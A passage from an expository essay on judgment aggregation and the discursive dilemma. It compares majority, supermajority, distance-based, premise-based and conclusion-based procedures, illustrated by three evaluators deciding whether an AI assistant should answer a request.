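For the evaluators' agenda, only the set {p, q, ¬r} needs checking, because the other minimally inconsistent sets have two members and no consistent person accepts both. The panel's judgments are therefore sure to be consistent if nobody accepts both p and q, if everyone who accepts p also accepts q, or if everyone who accepts q also accepts p. The original three evaluators meet none of these conditions. The government that voted on its budget deficit would have been sure to reach consistent judgments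 if every member had accepted the link between affordability and spending, because nobody could then have accepted that the deficit was affordable while rejecting the spending.

Value restriction is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If two evaluators who reject p, q and r join the original three, value restriction still fails, because for every pair of propositions in {p, q, ¬r}, some evaluator accepts both. Yet majorities now reject p, q and r, which is consistent. Majority judgments are consistent exactly when every minimally inconsistent set contains at least one proposition that no majority accepts. This condition nearly restates the goal, and a panel can check it only by counting the votes.

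A group with safe opinions also has little reason to look for an alternative to majority voting. Dietrich and List prove that majority voting is the only rule that treats all evaluators equally, treats acceptance and rejection alike, and always gives consistent results. The proof assumes that the rule must handle at least the simplest disagreements, in which the evaluators judge a single proposition and have no opinion on anything else. Unlike most theorems in the field, this one holds for almost any agenda.

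Whether a real group's opinions follow a safe pattern is an empirical question. List expects them to do so more often in expert panels or in societies with a strong left-right tradition than in large, diverse electorates. He adds that discussion might bring people's judgments closer to such a pattern, and the same might happen among AI agents that exchange arguments. But a panel that must always reach a decision needs a rule that also works when its members' judgments don't fit such a pattern.

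### Leaving questions open

List reports that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors criticized completeness as a "strong and unnatural assumption". People often suspend judgment, and a group could too. How much this helps depends on what else the group requires of its judgments.

One natural requirement is *deductive closure*, which means that the group accepts every proposition on its agenda that follows from those it has accepted. If r follows from p and q, for example, a group that accepts p and q must also accept r. This requirement rules out nearly every voting threshold. Suppose a panel of nine treats all evaluators and all propositions equally and accepts any proposition with at least eight supporters. If one evaluator rejects p and r, another rejects q and r, and the other seven accept all three, the panel accepts p and q but not r.

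1. One evaluator rejects p and a different one rejects q. Both propositions pass with eight votes, so r must pass with seven.
2. Seven votes must now be enough for any proposition. If two evaluators reject p and another two reject q, r must pass with five.
3. Five votes must now be enough. If four evaluators reject p and another four reject q, r must pass with one.
4. One vote must now be enough, and so are eight. If eight evaluators accept p and the ninth accepts ¬p, the group accepts both.

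Only unanimity avoids this slide, because two propositions that everyone accepts have the same supporters. If the group need not treat its members equally, it can also be an *oligarchy*, in which the group accepts exactly what all of a fixed set of evaluators, the oligarchs, accept. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one oligarch. Gärdenfors showed for a particular class of agendas that weakening completeness to deductive closure leaves only oligarchies. Dietrich and List, and independently Dokow and Holzman, extended the result to the kinds of agenda in the four theorems above.

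The earlier proof about dictators also shows why dropping completeness allows oligarchies. Its first four steps still work with minor changes, so the overlap of all the winning coalitions is a winning coalition. The fifth step used completeness to show that any set containing one particular member of that overlap must win. Without completeness, the overlap can contain several people, the oligarchs, and a coalition wins only if it includes all of them. Each oligarch can therefore block both a proposition and its negation. If the three evaluators formed an oligarchy of equals, they would reach no judgments at all, because they are not unanimous about p, q or r.

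#### Supermajorities

A group that also gives up deductive closure and requires only consistency can use a supermajority rule. Let k be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, its judgments are always consistent. On the evaluators' agenda k is 3, so acceptance takes more than two thirds of the group. A panel of nine needs seven votes, and a panel of three must be unanimous.

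The proof relies on finding one person who belongs to every supermajority. Suppose the panel of nine accepted p, q and ¬r with at least seven votes each. At most two evaluators reject each proposition, so at most six reject at least one, and at least three accept all of them. But p, q and ¬r are inconsistent, and every evaluator's judgments are consistent, so the panel cannot accept all three. In general, fewer than 1/k of the members reject each proposition in an accepted set of k, so fewer than all the members reject at least one, and somebody accepts the whole set.

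A lower threshold does not guarantee consistency. If six votes out of nine were enough, three evaluators could reject p, another three q and the last three ¬r, and every proposition in the inconsistent set would still pass. Endriss gives the same comparison for 30 evaluators, where a threshold of 21 guarantees consistency but 20 does not.

The threshold rises with the number of premises. If a conclusion requires m independent premises to be true, the set containing all the premises and the negation of the conclusion has m + 1 propositions. A panel of nine then needs seven votes for two or three premises, eight votes for four to seven, and unanimity for eight or more.

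The drawback of this method is deadlock. When six members of the panel accept p and three reject it, the group accepts neither p nor ¬p, so three members can block a decision in either direction. List thinks supermajority rules may suit bodies with a strong habit of consensus, such as the United Nations Security Council.

A group can also accept reasons without accepting the conclusion that follows from them. If two evaluators reject p and another two reject q, both premises pass with seven votes, but r has only five. The panel then holds that both conditions for answering are met but has no view on whether to answer. The assistant still has to act, and if its developers treat the lack of a verdict as a refusal, the original conflict returns in practice, because the assistant will refuse even though the panel holds that both conditions are met.

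### Letting the votes on one proposition affect another

According to List, giving up independence is arguably the most compelling way for a group to reach consistent judgments. The group can then decide r from the votes on p and q. The premise-based procedure works this way, as do rules that take propositions in a fixed order and let earlier judgments constrain later ones. Both give some propositions priority over others, but distance-based rules can treat all propositions alike. Gabriella Pigozzi brought these rules into the field in 2006 from computer scientists' work on merging conflicting bodies of information.

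The most common distance-based rule uses the *Hamming distance*, the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ. A proposition and its negation count once. The rule considers every judgment set that is consistent and complete, adds up its distances from the evaluators' judgment sets, and chooses the one with the smallest total. For the three evaluators, there are four candidates:

| Candidate (p, q, r) | Distance from evaluator 1 | Distance from evaluator 2 | Distance from evaluator 3 | Total |
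|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The evaluators' judgment sets tie at 4, so the panel still does not know whether the assistant should answer. The majority's judgments, "yes, yes, no", would total only 3, but the panel cannot choose them because they are inconsistent. The panel needs a separate way to break the tie, such as a chair's vote or a lottery.

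Ties are less common in larger groups with uneven majorities. Suppose that two of seven evaluators accept both premises, three accept only p and two accept only q. Majorities accept p by five to two, accept q by four to three and reject r by five to two, again a contradiction. The four candidates' total distances, in the order of the table, are now 10, 8, 10 and 11, so the panel concludes that the need is legitimate, the harm is more than little and the assistant should not answer. The rule overturns the narrowest majority, the one for q. It always does this when the majority judgments on this agenda are inconsistent, because overturning a majority adds its margin of victory to the total distance. The original panel tied because every majority was two to one.

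The group would have accepted q on the same four-to-three vote if the votes on other propositions had not caused a contradiction, so the rule violates independence. When the majority judgments are consistent, the distance-based rule returns them (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*).

A related method, the generalized Slater rule, finds the majority judgments and then picks the nearest consistent set, ignoring how large the majorities were. For the panel of seven, it would leave a three-way tie. Endriss constructs a case where ignoring the margins leads the rule to adopt a view held by only one of 21 judges. There are six possible grounds for a conclusion. The first is enough by itself, as are the next two together or the last three together. One judge accepts only the first ground, ten accept only the next two, and ten accept only the last three. All 21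 accept the conclusion, which appears on the agenda in two equivalent wordings, but no ground has a majority. The Slater rule adopts the lone judge's view because accepting the first ground is the smallest change that makes the majority judgments consistent. The rule that adds up distances adopts the view of the ten judges who rely on two grounds.

These rules count propositions, so their results can depend on how the agenda is written. If the three evaluators judged r in two equivalent wordings, the totals in the table would become 6, 5, 5 and 6. "Yes, yes, yes" would drop out, and the panel would refuse to answer even though nobody had changed her mind.

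#### Fairness to the worst-off evaluator

Adding up distances can let a large majority outweigh a minority completely. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, see this as a drawback in some settings, including aggregating moral choices for self-driving cars. They study two alternatives. One minimizes the furthest evaluator's distance from the result. The other minimizes the difference between the furthest and closest evaluators' distances from the result.

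These aims can conflict. Botan and colleagues describe two evaluators whose judgment sets differ on four propositions. One possible result differs from the first evaluator's judgments on one proposition and from the second's on three. Another differs from each evaluator's judgments on four. The first alternative selects the first result because its largest distance is three rather than four. The second alternative selects the second result because its distances are equal, even though it is further from both evaluators. In one of their examples, a kindergarten teacher is choosing toys for children who envy each other. The teacher may accept more dissatisfaction if the children share it equally. That choice is harder to defend for a panel whose members are trying to find the right answer.

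Both methods can depart from majority judgments even when those judgments are consistent. For example, if two evaluators disagree, adding a hundred more who share the first one's judgments doesn't change the compromise. Both methods also produce ties for the original three evaluators, among the same three candidates under the first method and among all four under the second.

#### The cost of finding the winner

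Four candidates are easy to compare by hand, but twenty independent premises allow more than a million consistent judgment sets. Endriss and colleagues proved that finding a winner under the distance-based rule is very hard in the worst case. A computer could do it efficiently with a hypothetical device that instantly solved any problem in NP, consulting it a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Each consultation would establish whether some consistent judgment set has a total distance of at most K, and halving the range of possible values of K each time would find the minimum. The problem is among the hardest that could be solved this way. By contrast, computers can quickly find the result of any voting threshold or of the usual premise-based procedure.

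This result concerns large agendas with complicated links between propositions. Endriss and colleagues also express the search as an integer program, a standard type of optimization problem for which software exists. For a panel that judges only a few propositions, ties and wording matter more than computing time. Giving up independence also means that participants may be able to gain by reporting false judgments.

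### How often majorities contradict themselves

A group may prefer to keep majority voting if contradictions are rare. List calculated how rare they are under various assumptions (*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, 2002; published in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*). He supposed that people judge independently of each other and that everyone has the same fixed probabilities of accepting both premises (p and q), only p, only q, or neither. The group contradicts itself exactly when more than half accept p, more than half accept q, and fewer than half accept both.

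The table gives some of his results, rounded to whole percentages. The first column lists the probabilities that a person accepts both premises, only p, only q and neither.

| Probabilities (%) | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26, 25, 25, 24 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 49, 20, 20, 11 | 12% | 36% | 58% | 78% |
| 51, 20, 20, 9 | 12% | 34% | 42% | 22% |
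| 55, 20, 20, 5 | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 1% |

In the first row, all four judgment sets are equally likely, an assumption known as *impartial culture*. With three people, six of the 64 possible profiles are contradictory, which gives the 9 per cent. In a large group, each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, and the two votes are independent, so both premises pass a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of the people accept both premises, so a majority almost certainly rejects r. The probability of a contradiction therefore approaches 25 per cent.

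Small changes in the probabilities have large effects in large groups. In the second row, each premise has expected support of 51 per cent. As the group grows, both premises become almost certain to pass and r almost certain to fail, so the probability of a contradiction approaches 100 per cent. The third and fourth rows differ mainly in whether slightly less or slightly more than half of the people are expected to accept both premises. The risk eventually goes to 100 per cent in the first case and to zero in the second. List proved that, in general, the risk approaches 100 per cent if the expected shares meet the three conditions for a contradiction, and zero if they clearly violate any of them.

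A panel of three is much less sensitive. It contradicts itself only if one member accepts both premises, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. Under List's assumptions, the probability of this is six times the product of the probabilities of a member holding each of these three positions, so it is at most 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

The 2005 article also considers the *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every way of dividing the group among the four judgment sets is equally likely. The risk is then 5 per cent for three people and approaches 12.5 per cent as the group grows.

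List also considered people who are more often right than wrong. Suppose p and q are both true, and each person independently has the same probability of judging each one correctly. If that probability is between 50 per cent and the square root of one half, about 71 per cent, a large group will almost certainly contradict itself, as in the earlier example of 101 evaluators with a 60 per cent chance of accepting each premise. If the probability is above that range, or at least one premise is false, the risk approaches zero as the group grows.

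#### Weaker assumptions about opinion

People rarely all draw their opinions from the same distribution. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let each person have a different one. An adversary assigns everyone a distribution from a permitted set, trying to make a contradiction as likely as possible. Each person's judgments are then an independent random draw from their own distribution, though the adversary can choose distributions that are related in any way. Liu and Xia also assume that every permitted distribution gives each possible combination of judgments on the premises at least some minimum probability.

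Their theorem covers any number of premises, any rule that derives the conclusion from them, and any voting thresholds. As the number of people, n, grows, the adversary's best result follows one of four patterns. Each row of the table applies only if none of the rows above it do. Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors".

| Highest likelihood of a contradiction | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No profile of n people produces a contradiction |
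| exp(−Θ(n)), falling exponentially | Every average opinion the adversary can arrange gives consistent group judgments, however any ties fall |
| Θ(n^(−1/2)), halving when the group quadruples | The conclusion just repeats or negates one premise, with matching thresholds |
| Θ(1), staying above a fixed positive level | All other cases |

Since r depends on both p and q, the third pattern cannot occur for the evaluators' agenda. As the panel grows, the worst-case risk of a contradiction therefore either falls exponentially or never goes away. Liu and Xia illustrate both outcomes for majority voting. The risk falls exponentially if each person has either a 64 or a 70 per cent chance of accepting both premises, and the other combinations are equally likely. It stays above a fixed level if some people follow impartial culture and the rest have a 32 per cent chance each of accepting both premises,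 only p, or only q. Even then, an adversary trying to prevent contradictions could not make the risk vanish. Simulations with a million trials for each assignment of distributions matched the theorem.

The theorem also settles cases that List left open, in which the expected support for a proposition exactly equals the threshold. It does not cover people whose random errors are linked, for instance because they copy each other, and Liu and Xia leave open what happens on more complicated agendas. There is also little evidence about how often real groups contradict themselves. Liu and Xia point out that many of the classic applications are in high-stakes fields such as the courts, where decisions are infrequent and privacy limits the data researchers can get.

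## Should a group vote on reasons or on conclusions?

The assistant answers if the three evaluators vote on the user's need and the likely harm, but refuses if they vote only on whether it should answer. Both procedures avoid the contradiction, so consistency alone is not a reason to choose one over the other. The debate has focused on what a group owes to the people its decisions affect and on which procedure gets the right answer more often.

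### Deriving the conclusion from the premises

Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, defined the premise-based procedure for any agenda. The group first picks some propositions from the agenda, with their negations, to serve as premises. It takes a majority vote on each premise, and the negation wins any tie. Call the set of winners P*. The group's judgment set is then

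F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {x on the agenda : P* entails x}

The group accepts the propositions that win the vote and everything on the agenda that follows from them. For the three evaluators, P* is {p, q}, and r follows under their shared rule, so the result is {p, q, r}.

The conclusion-based procedure is simpler. As Dietrich and List define it in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), the group accepts the conclusion r if more evaluators accept r than reject it, and otherwise accepts ¬r. It makes no other judgments. List notes that a group could replace majority voting in either procedure with another method, such as a higher threshold.

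The premise-based procedure gives consistent results if the premises are *logically independent*, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible. Need and harm are logically independent because a request may or may not serve a legitimate need, whether or not answering it would do much harm. For each premise, the group accepts either the premise or its negation but not both, so the accepted answers can all be true together, along with everything that follows from them.

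By contrast, p and r are not logically independent, because the shared rule forbids accepting r while rejecting p. A panel with an odd number of members could still vote on both without contradicting the rule, since any two majorities share at least one member. According to *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010), majority voting needs only a weaker condition than independence: no minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions may consist entirely of premises.

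Completeness depends instead on whether the premises form a *logical basis* for the agenda, meaning that every possible set of answers to them settles all the other propositions. The evaluators' p and q form a basis, because each of the four combinations of answers settles r. But p and r do not, because a panel that rejected both would have no view on harm, since a request without a legitimate need may be harmful or harmless. If the evaluators also put their shared rule on the agenda as a proposition, they need to vote on it as well as on p and q.

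Dietrich proved that when a group has an odd number of members and the premises are logically independent and form a basis, the premise-based procedure is the only aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity, and is also systematic and monotonic on the premises.

A panel of five shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a premise depends only on how many evaluators support it. If two evaluators accept p, the other three accept ¬p, and the group must accept exactly one of the two. If two supporters were enough, the group would accept p and reject ¬p, so three supporters would be too few. But monotonicity forbids a proposition to fail because it gained a supporter. Three supporters are therefore enough and two are not, which is majority voting. The same argument covers splits of four to one and five to zero, and the group's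 judgments on the basis determine the rest.

Dietrich limits systematicity to the premises so that a group can accept r *because* it accepts p and q. He leaves open which propositions should be premises, and whoever chooses them gains some power.

### Overturning a unanimous verdict

In the original example, the premise-based procedure reaches a conclusion that two of the three evaluators reject. With three premises, it can reach a conclusion that everyone rejects, as it did with the employees and the safety device. Suppose the evaluators add a third premise, s, that the assistant can answer accurately, and agree it should answer if and only if p, q and s all hold.

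| | p: legitimate need | q: little harm | s: accurate answer | r: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based result | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the panel concludes that the assistant should answer, although no evaluator thinks so.

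With only two premises, it is impossible for a majority to accept each premise while everyone rejects the conclusion r. If everyone rejects r, each evaluator rejects at least one premise, so there are at least as many rejections as evaluators. But if both premises pass, fewer than half the evaluators reject each one, so there are fewer rejections than evaluators. With more premises, the majorities for each premise can be larger even though everyone rejects the conclusion. If nine evaluators each reject a different one of nine premises, every premise passes by eight votes to one, and all nine evaluators still reject the conclusion.

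A group might therefore want to vote on the premises but promise never to overturn a judgment that all its members share. This promise is stronger than the unanimity preservation in the four theorems about dictators, because the group must accept any single proposition that everyone accepts, even when members disagree about others, and not just adopt a whole judgment set that everyone holds.

Philippe Mongin showed in 2008 that the promise can be impossible to keep. In his theorem, which he restates in his 2012 survey, the premises are the simplest propositions, those without "and", "or" or "not". On agendas with rich enough logical links, any rule that decides each of these propositions separately and respects every unanimous judgment is a dictatorship.

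Dietrich and Mongin extended the theorem to any choice of premises and identified exactly when the trouble arises. They state three conditions:

- Some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises.
- Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its premises are negated.
- A chain of conditional entailments leads from every premise to every other, with only premises as its links, though any proposition on the agenda may help with a step.

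If all three hold, the only rules that vote on each premise separately and keep the promise let one person dictate every judgment on the premises. If the premises also form a basis, that person dictates all the other judgments too. A group that gives up completeness but keeps deductive closure can have several oligarchs instead of one dictator. For groups of three or more, the converses of these results also hold, so if a condition fails, some other rule is available.

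The original agenda has only two premises, so no minimally inconsistent set contains three of them. Majority voting on need and harm therefore always gives a consistent result.

The agenda in the table meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because rejecting one premise never helps anyone to accept another. This leaves one way to avoid a dictatorship. The panel could accept a premise only if more than two thirds of its members do, and otherwise reject it. As with the supermajority rules, if all three premises passed, at least one evaluator would accept all of them and hence r, so the panel would never accept r when every evaluator rejects it. But each premise in the table has exactly two thirds of the votes, so the panel would reject all three despite their majority support. It would also need more votes to accept a premise than to reject one. If the panel insists on the same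 standard for all premises and their negations, Dietrich and Mongin's first two conditions are enough to leave only dictatorships.

The problem arises again with only two requirements if the evaluators also vote on the rule that connects them to r. Suppose evaluator 1 rejects p, evaluator 2 rejects q, and evaluator 3 accepts both but rejects the rule because she thinks answering requires something more. All three reject r. Yet p, q and the rule each pass by two votes to one, and together they entail r. In classical logic this agenda meets all three conditions, so different thresholds no longer help.

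Mongin doubts that classical logic suits this case. Someone may deny that r depends only on p and q because she thinks a further condition matters, yet accept p, q and r because she finds that condition satisfied. Her judgments are inconsistent in classical logic, where "r if and only if p and q" is true whenever all three are true. They are consistent in logics that treat "if" as more than a comparison of truth values, and in those logics the chain of entailments no longer holds. But this only removes the proof that there must be a dictator. Majority voting on the premises still overturns the unanimous refusal, because the evaluators' judgments are consistent under either logic.

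How bad such a reversal is depends on how much weight a unanimous verdict deserves. Mongin calls agreement *spurious* when people reach the same judgment for conflicting reasons, and he suggests dropping the promise to follow unanimous verdicts instead of the vote on premises. In the table, two of the three evaluators reject each reason for refusing, but all three would refuse if they decided alone. Many writers tolerate the premise-based procedure's weak response to individual opinion. Mongin replies that the theorems make this democratic weakness look irreparable, because requiring modestly more responsiveness is enough to produce a dictator.

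### Public reasons and private reasons

Pettit defends the premise-based procedure despite this weakness. He argues that a group that claims to act on reasons should hold itself to them, as a reasonable person would, even when its members' votes on the conclusion go the other way. The philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz explain the political appeal of this view in *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). Voting on premises puts the group's reasons on public record, so people can contest a decision by attacking a premise. For example, if the panel refuses a user's request after voting on need and harm, she can dispute its finding about harm, whereas she would learn only how many evaluators were against her if they had voted on the conclusion alone.

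Pettit thinks this obligation is stronger for some groups than for others. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarizes two kinds of group for which he considers collective consistency necessary. One is a committee that must judge cases by set criteria, such as a jury, an awards panel or a trust that follows its founder's instructions. The other is a political movement that claims to stand for a coherent set of principles and may lose members if its positions are inconsistent. A panel of evaluators that carries out an employer's written policy resembles the committee, but a panel whose members simply report what they would like the assistant to do resembles neither group.

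The opposing view is that a group should decide what to do without ruling on its members' reasons. Dietrich and List describe this as a minimal liberal idea and connect it with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized" decisions, which people can support together without agreeing on the theory behind them. Evaluators 2 and 3 can agree to refuse the request even though each thinks the other's reason is mistaken. If they had to settle their dispute about need and harm first, they might never reach a decision, or one of them might have to endorse a reason she considers false.

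Voting only on conclusions works best for a decision that nobody will need to build on. Mongin thinks that Kornhauser and Sager were originally concerned with the consistency of courts over time. He imagines a fourth judge who must decide a case after three others have separately ruled on similar ones. She can follow their verdicts alone or also use their findings on the issues. Suppose a later user has the same need as the first, but an answer would plainly do no harm. The fourth judge would get little guidance from a record containing only the word "refused", but a recorded finding that the need was legitimate would settle half the question.

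Kornhauser and Sager doubted that either procedure is always right. Voting on the case respects each judge's complete reasoning, including the verdict she would reach alone, while voting on the issues ensures that the court decides for the kind of reasons the law allows. When the results differ, a court cannot do both. Mongin reports that Kornhauser and Sager favoured different procedures in different circumstances. They therefore wanted judges to take a metavote on which procedure to use.

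A metavote on which procedure to use helps only if the judges' views about procedure do not depend on the case in front of them. If each judge backs whichever procedure gives the verdict she wants, then whenever the procedures disagree, the majority on the conclusion also wins the metavote, and the court reaches the conclusion-based verdict. Among the three evaluators, evaluators 2 and 3 would outvote evaluator 1.

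A commenter on the forum post raises a different objection to voting on premises. Judges may share a doubt but disagree about which premise it counts against. In the contract case, one judge may find that the defendant's action was not what the contract forbade, and another that the contract did not forbid what the defendant did. They have noticed the same mismatch, but the first votes against the breach and the second against the obligation, so both premises pass. The same could happen with the evaluators. If both dissenters suspect that the user will misuse the answer, evaluator 2 may record this as harm and evaluator 3 as the lack of a legitimate need. A majority would then share the worry, but only a minority would vote against each premise. Clear definitions of the premises reduce this risk, but a vote on the conclusion avoids it.

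### Which procedure is right more often?

If the question has a correct answer, the group can also compare the procedures by how often they find it. The usual starting point is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that an odd number of voters, at least three, judge one proposition. Each voter has the same probability of being right, more than 50 but less than 100 per cent, and whether one voter is right does not affect whether the others are. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

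Suppose three evaluators each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about any premise. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Bovens and Rabinowicz extended this reasoning to a conclusion that requires two premises, using the example of a professor who deserves tenure only if her teaching and her research are both good enough. They assume that the premises are true or false independently of each other, and that being right about one does not make a voter more likely to be right about the other. Their model gives these probabilities of a correct verdict for the three evaluators:

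| Which premises are true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |
| Average over four equally likely states | 81% | 81% |

When both premises are true, the premise-based verdict is right only if the majority is right about each premise, which has a probability of 0.784², or 61 per cent. Under the conclusion-based procedure, an evaluator votes correctly only if she is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49 per cent. A majority of three such evaluators is also right about 49 per cent of the time.

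When neither premise is true, voting on the conclusion becomes the more accurate method. The premise-based verdict is wrong only if the majority is wrong about both premises, which happens 5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who votes on the conclusion is wrong only if she misjudges both premises, and a majority of such voters is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

The averages are nearly equal because the second row counts twice, once for each premise that might be the true one. They are also less impressive than they look, because a panel that refused every request would be right in three of the four states, or 75 per cent of the time.

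The near-tie depends on how often the premises are true. If each is true 70 per cent of the time, the premise-based procedure is right 74 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 70 per cent. If each is true only 30 per cent of the time, the premise-based procedure is right 87 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 89 per cent. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise found, more generally, that the premise-based procedure is usually more reliable, but that the conclusion-based one can be more reliable in small groups of less competent voters who judge propositions that are seldom true.

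The conclusion-based procedure's advantage comes from verdicts that are right by accident. When a request is harmless but the user has no legitimate need for it, an evaluator who gets both points wrong will still correctly refuse, because her two mistakes cancel out. If the panel wants to be right for the right reasons, such verdicts do not count. The premise-based procedure then succeeds 61 per cent of the time in every state, and the conclusion-based procedure 49 per cent. The premise-based procedure can never do worse by this standard, because if most evaluators are right about both premises, a majority is also right about each one. It can do better because a majority can be right about each premise even when fewer than half of the evaluators are right about both.

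Pettit's supporters have reason to adopt this stricter standard, since they want groups to know things, not just guess correctly. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief from a reliable method. On that definition, the conclusion-based procedure produces more knowledge wherever it is right more often, regardless of its voters' reasons.

The two procedures also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. In the equally likely case, the premise-based panel answers about 13 per cent of the requests it should refuse and refuses 39 per cent of those it should answer. For the conclusion-based panel, the figures are 8 and 51 per cent. A developer who fears harmful answers much more than needless refusals might prefer the conclusion-based panel, even though the average error rates match. Bovens and Rabinowicz list how much each kind of error matters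 among the questions their model leaves open.

#### Large groups

As the panel grows, the premise-based verdict becomes almost certain to be right whichever premises are true, because the jury theorem applies to each premise. With 101 evaluators who are each right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, the verdict is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The conclusion-based verdict also becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, if at least one premise is false. But when both premises are true, each evaluator has only a 49 per cent chance of accepting r, so adding evaluators makes the panel more likely to be wrong. Its chance of being right in that case falls to about 42 per cent with 101 evaluators and about 2 per cent with 10,001. A very large panel would refuse nearly everything, and its average accuracy over the four states would fall back to 75 per cent.

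This failure disappears if each evaluator is right about each premise more than about 71 per cent of the time, because she then has a better than even chance of being right about both. List found that when both premises are true, large groups almost always contradict themselves in a range below that level. The threshold rises to about 79 per cent for three premises and 87 per cent for five.

#### Close votes

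The premise-based procedure has a weakness in small panels that these averages don't show. The commenter on the forum post complains that the procedure rounds each vote to "true" or "false" and then derives the conclusion from the rounded values. The jury model lets us measure what this rounding loses.

Suppose again that each premise is as likely to be true as false before anyone votes. If two evaluators accept a premise and one rejects it, the opposing votes cancel out and the remaining vote makes the premise 70 per cent likely to be true. In the original example, p and q each pass by two to one, so the probability that both are true is 0.7², or 49 per cent. The votes support answering, since they raise this probability from 25 per cent, but r is still about as likely to be false as true. The premise-based procedure nevertheless treats r as established.

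With three premises, each passing by two to one, the probability that all are true drops to 34 per cent. The unanimous refusal in the earlier table is therefore right about two times in three, and the panel would do better to respect it. But in the extreme case of nine evaluators and nine premises, each passing by eight to one, each premise is more than 99 per cent likely to be true, and the probability that all nine are true is about 98 per cent. The unanimous refusal is then almost certainly wrong, because each evaluator has probably made a single mistake that the other eight can correct. Whether a group should overturn a unanimous verdict therefore depends on the size of the majorities for the premises, which the premise-based procedure ignores.

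#### When the premises are about values

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, notes that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers, and that others see no reason to expect ordinary citizens to find them. Both doubts also apply to a premise such as "the user has a legitimate need".

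Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some settings the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they point out that people who lose a vote often think the majority made a mistake, even while they accept its authority. The losers may argue that the decision does not serve the group's own goals, a claim that can be true or false. There can also be a correct answer under Kornhauser and Sager's shared criteria, for instance if the employer's policy defines a legitimate need.

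The accuracy argument assumes not only that a correct answer exists, but also that each evaluator is right more often than not. This is hard to verify for value claims because there are no known correct answers to check against. If evaluators are right about a moral premise only 40 per cent of the time, the theorem implies that a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Their mistakes must also be independent, but people who share an upbringing, or models that share training data, may share moral blind spots. The figures therefore support voting on premises most strongly when the premises are factual or the evaluators apply a common standard. If they disagree about which standard is right, the accuracy argument gives them little help, and they still face the dispute over public reasons.

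### Which procedure do people prefer?

Early studies of juries suggested that people like to work through the reasons first. *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009) describes two of them. Reid Hastie and colleagues reported in 1983 that juries that discussed the evidence before turning to the verdict worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. In a 1991 experiment by Tatsuya Kameda, people on the losing side agreed more with the group's final judgment when the group had discussed the elements of the case separately. Both studies examined how groups talk, but neither asked people to choose between counting votes on the reasons and counting votes on the conclusion.

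In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people to compare voting on reasons with voting on conclusions. They read about seven administrators deciding whether an employee fitted the profile for a new position. Four administrators thought she met the first criterion and four thought she met the second, but only two thought she met both. The participants saw all the votes and rated which procedure they agreed with more.

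Bonnefon varied two features of the story. Either everybody coveted the position or nobody wanted it. The criteria were either being young and speaking three languages, or being young and having strong experience managing teams, two qualities that seldom go together. The table shows how many people preferred separate votes on the criteria.

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
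| Position nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

Support for voting on the criteria was higher when it benefited the employee, and also when the criteria were hard to combine. But simplicity had by far the largest effect. Most participants found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. The percentages leave out people who chose the middle of the scale, so 35 per cent support for one procedure does not mean 65 per cent support for the other.

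In his later article, Bonnefon tested whether the same person would switch procedures when only the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' votes on whether an employee was competent and whether he was motivated. Four experts judged him competent and four judged him motivated, but only two judged him both. Later the participants saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated" instead. With the positive wording, 61 per cent followed the separate votes and called the employee competent and motivated, but only 45 per cent followed them and called him incompetent and unmotivated when the wording was negative.

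The second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". Three of the seven experts credited the employee with each quality, and five credited him with at least one. In the positive version, the single vote on the whole statement gave the more favourable result, and 57 per cent of participants followed it. In the negative version, where it would have labelled the employee "incompetent or unmotivated", 44 per cent followed it. In both experiments, people leaned towards whichever procedure was more favourable to the employee. All participants saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the difference, although Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

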